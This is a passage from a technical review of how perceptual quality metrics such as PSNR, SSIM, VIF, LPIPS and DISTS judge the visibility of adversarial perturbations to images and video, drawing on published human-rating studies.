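Noise with a standard deviation of 5 levels gives a PSNR of 34.2 dB in both a smooth sky (σ = 1) and gravel (σ = 30). With the usual *C*₂ of 58.5, SSIM is 0.71 in the sky and 0.99 in the gravel.

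Yet Hammou and colleagues found that SSIM barely accounted for masking in their tests. This may be because *C*₂ is larger than the variance of a faint background, so masking has little effect on the score until σ passes about 5 levels. Averaging over the whole picture can also hide local noise. If the sky fills a tenth of the frame and the attack adds this noise only there, the overall SSIM is still 0.97.

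VIF can penalize noise more in textured areas than in smooth ones, even though texture masks noise. In a simplified version at a single scale, a window of the original carries information proportional to log(1 + σ²/*n*), where *n* is the fixed noise that stands for the eye and brain. The attack's noise, *v*, reduces this to log(1 + σ²/(*n* + *v*)). A smooth sky carries little information, so noise can't destroy much. In a picture that is half sky and half gravel, with the same values as before and *n* = 2, noise on the sky lowers VIF only to 0.94, while the same noise on the gravel lowers it to 0.60. Attacks that use texture can still have a good VIF, as IOI did, because the logarithm means that concentrated noise lowers VIF less than the same amount spread thinly.

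LPIPS did best of these metrics over stripes and noise, although its training included no such patterns. It may have done well because its formula scales the network's responses at each position to a common length, so a small change counts for less where the picture already causes strong responses.

### Coarse and fine detail

People are most sensitive to patterns with two to four light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle. On a screen with 60 pixels per degree, which Hammou and colleagues assumed for most tests, each of these cycles is 15 to 30 pixels wide. A pattern that alternates at every pixel has 30 cycles per degree and is much harder to see. Moving closer to the screen makes this pattern look coarser, but most metrics don't account for viewing distance.

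PSNR gives the same result for coarse and fine patterns of equal strength, but SSIM responds most to fine ones. A broad blotch barely varies within one small window, so it mainly changes the window's average brightness, which SSIM penalises very lightly. If a blotch raises a window's brightness from 100 to 105, SSIM for that window is 0.999. Fine noise with the same mean squared error gave an SSIM of 0.71 in the smooth sky. MS-SSIM partly corrects this by also comparing shrunken copies of the image, where a blotch becomes a finer pattern. LPIPS, like people, responds most to patterns of medium coarseness, but its peak is at a different coarseness from theirs.

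The advantage of making distortion fine rather than coarse also shrinks as contrast increases. Well above the threshold of visibility, people see coarse and fine patterns of equal contrast as about equally strong. None of the 34 metrics reproduced both this and the differences at low contrast. Making an attack's distortion fine may therefore do much less to hide it at a large budget than at a small one, although no rating study of attacks has isolated this effect.

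### Colour and brightness

Pixel norms weight red, green and blue equally. Raising all three channels by 5 levels brightens a pixel, while raising red and blue by 5 and lowering green by 5 mostly changes its colour. The two changes have the same size under every Lp norm.

Metrics that first convert the picture to greyscale have the opposite problem. With the usual weights of 0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue, the brightening changes the grey value by 5 levels and the colour change by only 0.87. PSNR calculated on brightness is then about 15 dB higher for the colour change. Researchers often calculate SSIM and VIF on brightness alone too, and these metrics then also miss colour.

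LPIPS uses colour, but Hammou and colleagues found that it generally gives colour differences too much weight. An attack that tints a picture could therefore look less distorted than its LPIPS score suggests. The human data behind this finding come from people matching the strength of coloured and grey patterns in a laboratory.

Sen and colleagues' panda image offers some support from photographs. People noticed scattered changes to all three channels at about half the strength needed for them to notice changes to red alone. But the red changes covered three times as many pixels, so colour was not the only difference.

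### Repeated patterns

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is one pattern that an attacker adds to every image. *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* describes three ways to make one. The attacker can average the perturbations found for many training images, optimise a single pattern over all of them, or train a network to generate it. The pattern isn't adapted to each picture, so some of it will fall on smooth areas such as sky.

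The pattern's regularity may make it more visible. Random noise spreads its energy over many spatial frequencies, while a repeated pattern concentrates it in a few, where the contrast can exceed the threshold for detection. Lp norms and PSNR don't depend on how the changes are arranged. SSIM compares structure, but only within small windows whose scores it averages, so it doesn't capture the pattern's repetition across the image.

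This explanation remains an inference. UAP ranked last with raters in the video study, but it also ranked last on the four computed metrics, so its rank needs no special explanation. A direct test would be to shuffle blocks of the pattern, which leaves every Lp norm unchanged before clipping, and ask people to choose between the original and shuffled versions. The shuffled pattern would no longer fool the model, but that doesn't matter for a test of visibility.

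### Flicker

If an attacker perturbs each frame separately, the perturbation can change abruptly between frames even when the scene is still. FGSM is especially prone to this because it keeps only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny change in the gradient can flip a pixel's perturbation from −8 to +8 levels. Both frames still have a PSNR of about 30 dB.

People are most sensitive to flicker at about 8 cycles per second. At 25 frames per second, a perturbation that reverses on every frame flickers at 12.5 cycles per second, while one that changes at random includes slower flicker near the peak. Metrics that score each frame separately can't detect flicker, and most video metrics use only a couple of frames at a time, too few to distinguish slow flicker from fast. Of the five video metrics with flicker scores and no machine-learned add-on, only FovVideoVDP and ColorVideoVDP predicted human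 sensitivity, with scores of 0.68 and 0.52. VMAF scored 0.21. These tests used a plain flickering disc, so they don't measure how visible flickering grain is.

According to *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of No-Reference Image and Video Quality Assessment Models* (2025), the FM-GOAT attack reduces flicker by attacking only every twelfth frame directly. It then estimates how the scene moves, and shifts and blends the perturbations to fill in the frames between. Its designers saw flicker when they attacked every frame separately, and sudden jumps when they repeated the last perturbation. However, their human trials used only still images.

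The votes on video clips don't isolate the effect of flicker either. UAP adds the same pattern to every frame, so the perturbation doesn't flicker, yet raters liked it least. Flicker can't, then, be the main reason for the whole ranking. Showing raters the moving clips and also single frames would reveal how much flicker contributes.

### How attacks use these effects

Many attacks that aim to be less visible multiply an ordinary perturbation by a map of weights:

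$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, m(x) \odot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x M(x)\big)$$

Here *M* is the score the attacker wants to raise, *m* gives a weight to each pixel value, and ⊙ means multiplication value by value. The weights are larger where the designer expects changes to be less noticeable.

Weighting increases the measured distortion. In the simple linear model from the first section, an attack that changes only a quarter of the pixel values needs a budget four times as large for the same effect. Its mean squared error is then four times as high and its PSNR 6 dB lower. The attack looks cleaner only if texture hides the larger changes.

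A just-noticeable-difference (JND) map estimates how much each pixel can change before people notice. AdvJND scales FGSM's perturbation by such a map. The human evidence that this helps is weak, since raters put AdvJND slightly below plain FGSM in the video study. One difficulty is that the map describes changes at the threshold of visibility. If the attacker has to scale up the whole map to fool the model, the changes may become visible everywhere, and the map doesn't predict which will look worst.

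In the one-step video trials, NVW differed from FGSM mainly in its local-variance weights, which are larger in textured areas, so comparing the two comes close to testing the weights alone. Based on the scores, NVW would win only about 55% of the votes against FGSM, and the intervals overlap. Göpfert and colleagues found stronger evidence with still images that distortion is less noticeable in detailed areas. When two attacks made the classifier equally certain of the wrong label, people noticed the one confined to detailed areas much less often.

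Noise can also register as useful texture in a variance map. Shumitskaya and colleagues show an example in which NVW and AdvJND give weight to a slightly noisy background, where the perturbation may be plainly visible. In another example, NVW, FGSM and the attack by Korhonen and You are hard to see on stone but visible in the sky. Both observations fit what is known about masking, but they come from the researchers' inspection of a few frames.

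**Limits on low-frequency change.** SSAH penalises changes to an image's coarse content, while IOI does not alter the original's strongest frequency components, which are mostly coarse. Shumitskaya and colleagues justify IOI's approach by citing contrast masking. People are also less sensitive to fine detail, but that is a separate effect and applies even on a plain background.

Raters clearly preferred IOI to FGSM, but IOI combines the frequency limit with its own variance weights, so it is unclear from the votes which of the two helped. Testing IOI with only the limit, with only the weights, and with both would separate their effects.

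### When the attack optimises the metric

Attackers can also use a full-reference metric within the attack to search for a perturbation with a large effect and a small measured distance. That distance is then no longer independent evidence that the change is hard to see.

We can treat the metric's output as true visibility plus an error. A search for low outputs finds perturbations that are hard to see, but also ones whose visibility the metric underestimates. If visibility and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a perturbation that scores two units below average is, on average, only one unit less visible than average, and error accounts for the other unit. An attack that follows the metric's gradient can produce a larger underestimate, because it searches for changes to which the metric responds too little.

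In Laidlaw and colleagues' study, LPIPS correlated highly with raters' answers, but this result came mostly from attacks that had not optimised LPIPS. It is therefore limited evidence about attacks that do optimise it.

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested how easily an attack can change which of two distorted images a metric rates as closer to the original. They used 12,227 sets, each with an original and two distorted versions, keeping only those for which all five human raters had agreed on the closer version. They then perturbed the version that the metric rated as closer until the metric rated the other one as closer.

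The FGSM budget went up to about 6 levels out of 255, and the PGD budget up to about 4. A third attack changed a single pixel. The table shows how often the metric agreed with people before the attacks, and how often each attack reversed the metric's choice in cases where they had agreed.

| Metric | Agreement before attack | Reversed by FGSM | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
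| L2 | 80% | 39% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 81% | 70% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| DISTS | 91% | 27% | 21% | 67% |

After PGD, LPIPS still matched the human choice on only 20% of the sets, compared with 61% for L2 and 72% for DISTS. A metric that matches people well on ordinary distortions can therefore do worse than a plain pixel norm under attack. The DISTS result shows that a learned metric can resist some attacks, although the single-pixel attack reversed two thirds of its rankings.

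Ghildyal and Liu relied on the small size of the changes and their own inspection, and did not ask people to judge the images again after the attacks. This is reasonable for PGD against LPIPS, where the changes averaged only 1.3 levels (root mean square), but less convincing for the one-pixel attack. In the example they describe as hardly visible, the same average is 1.38 levels over a 64×64-pixel patch. If all three channels changed equally, the attacked pixel changed by about 88 levels in each, which people might well notice on a smooth background.

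In these attacks, LPIPS overstated the effect of a faint change. An attacker who uses LPIPS as a constraint would benefit from the opposite error, where a visible change has a small LPIPS distance. Ghildyal and Liu also demonstrated a reverse attack, which makes the less similar image score as closer to the original.

In *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics* (2022), Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin provide direct human evidence that metric scores can rise while quality falls. They trained small neural networks to alter a picture just before JPEG compression. Each network learned to improve the compressed picture's score on one metric, measured against the unaltered original. People then compared the result with an ordinary JPEG of the same picture.

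| Target metric | Preprocessed version chosen by the metric | Preprocessed version chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| DISTS | 73.8% | 22.4% |
| LPIPS | 90.0% | 32.2% |
| HaarPSI | 57.5% | 17.9% |
| VIF | 76.3% | 1.3% |

The gap is widest for VIF. Increasing contrast is an easy way to raise VIF, even when people dislike the result. HaarPSI is a weaker example because its average score fell slightly on the pictures that people judged.

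A later version of the study, with ten metrics and 1,027 participants (up from 531), again found that visual quality fell or stayed the same while the scores rose. The networks were not designed to hide their changes, so neither version measures how well people can detect a hidden attack. Both show that a better full-reference score is poor evidence of quality once someone has optimised for it.

Something similar can happen when nobody intends to cheat. According to *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, optimising an image for LPIPS tends to make it brighter, which could be harmful in medical imaging. Some video encoders also have a setting that optimises video for VMAF.

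### Combining several metrics

Attackers who want less visible perturbations and researchers who want fairer measures can use several metrics with different weaknesses. Siniukov and colleagues found that optimising for one metric usually lowered scores on others, and that PSNR and SSIM were the best at detecting this optimisation. But DISTS did not detect it in networks trained on LPIPS, possibly because the two metrics have similar structures.

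Shared errors limit how much a combination helps. If *k* metrics have errors of variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

In the earlier example, a perturbation scored two units below average, but the true reduction in visibility was one unit. If that score were the mean of three metrics, the true reduction would be 1.5 units if their errors were unrelated, but only 1.2 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5.

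Ghildyal and Liu found that similarity metrics share some weaknesses. They built perturbations against LPIPS with AlexNet, by shifting pixels and then applying 20 PGD steps, and tested them unchanged on other metrics. The perturbations reversed 43% of the correct choices made by LPIPS with a different network and 33% of those made by DISTS, but only 12% of those made by L2. Adding a second learned metric to LPIPS may therefore give less protection than adding a pixel norm such as L2.

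The FM-GOAT paper tests combinations of constraints in its attack. With LPIPS as the only constraint, the LPIPS distance fell by 52% compared with an unconstrained attack, but DISTS and PieAPP fell by only 6–7%, so most of the apparent improvement was specific to LPIPS. With L2, SSIM and LPIPS together, the LPIPS distance fell by 54% and the other two by about 30%. SSIM alone reduced the learned metrics by 20–25%, so it probably accounts for most of the drop in DISTS and PieAPP. However, SSIM alone also reduced the attack's effect on the target by 12%, and weaker attacks are usually less visible by any measure.

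FM-GOAT narrowly ranked first in the human trials reported in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of No-Reference Image and Video Quality Assessment Models*. This is consistent with the argument for combining metrics, but FM-GOAT's texture mask may explain much of the result. The attack by Korhonen and You did almost as well with a texture map and no full-reference metric. Testing FM-GOAT with and without the mask, and with one constraint or three, would separate the effect of the mask from that of combining metrics.

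Fazlija and colleagues' aggregate of several metrics nearly reversed the human order, which shows that an average can be badly wrong when the metrics have the same flaw. L2, SSIM and LPIPS have the same flaw for video, since all three compare single frames and can't detect flicker. The result doesn't refute the use of several constraints in an attack like FM-GOAT, because Fazlija and colleagues used the aggregate only to judge finished attacks.
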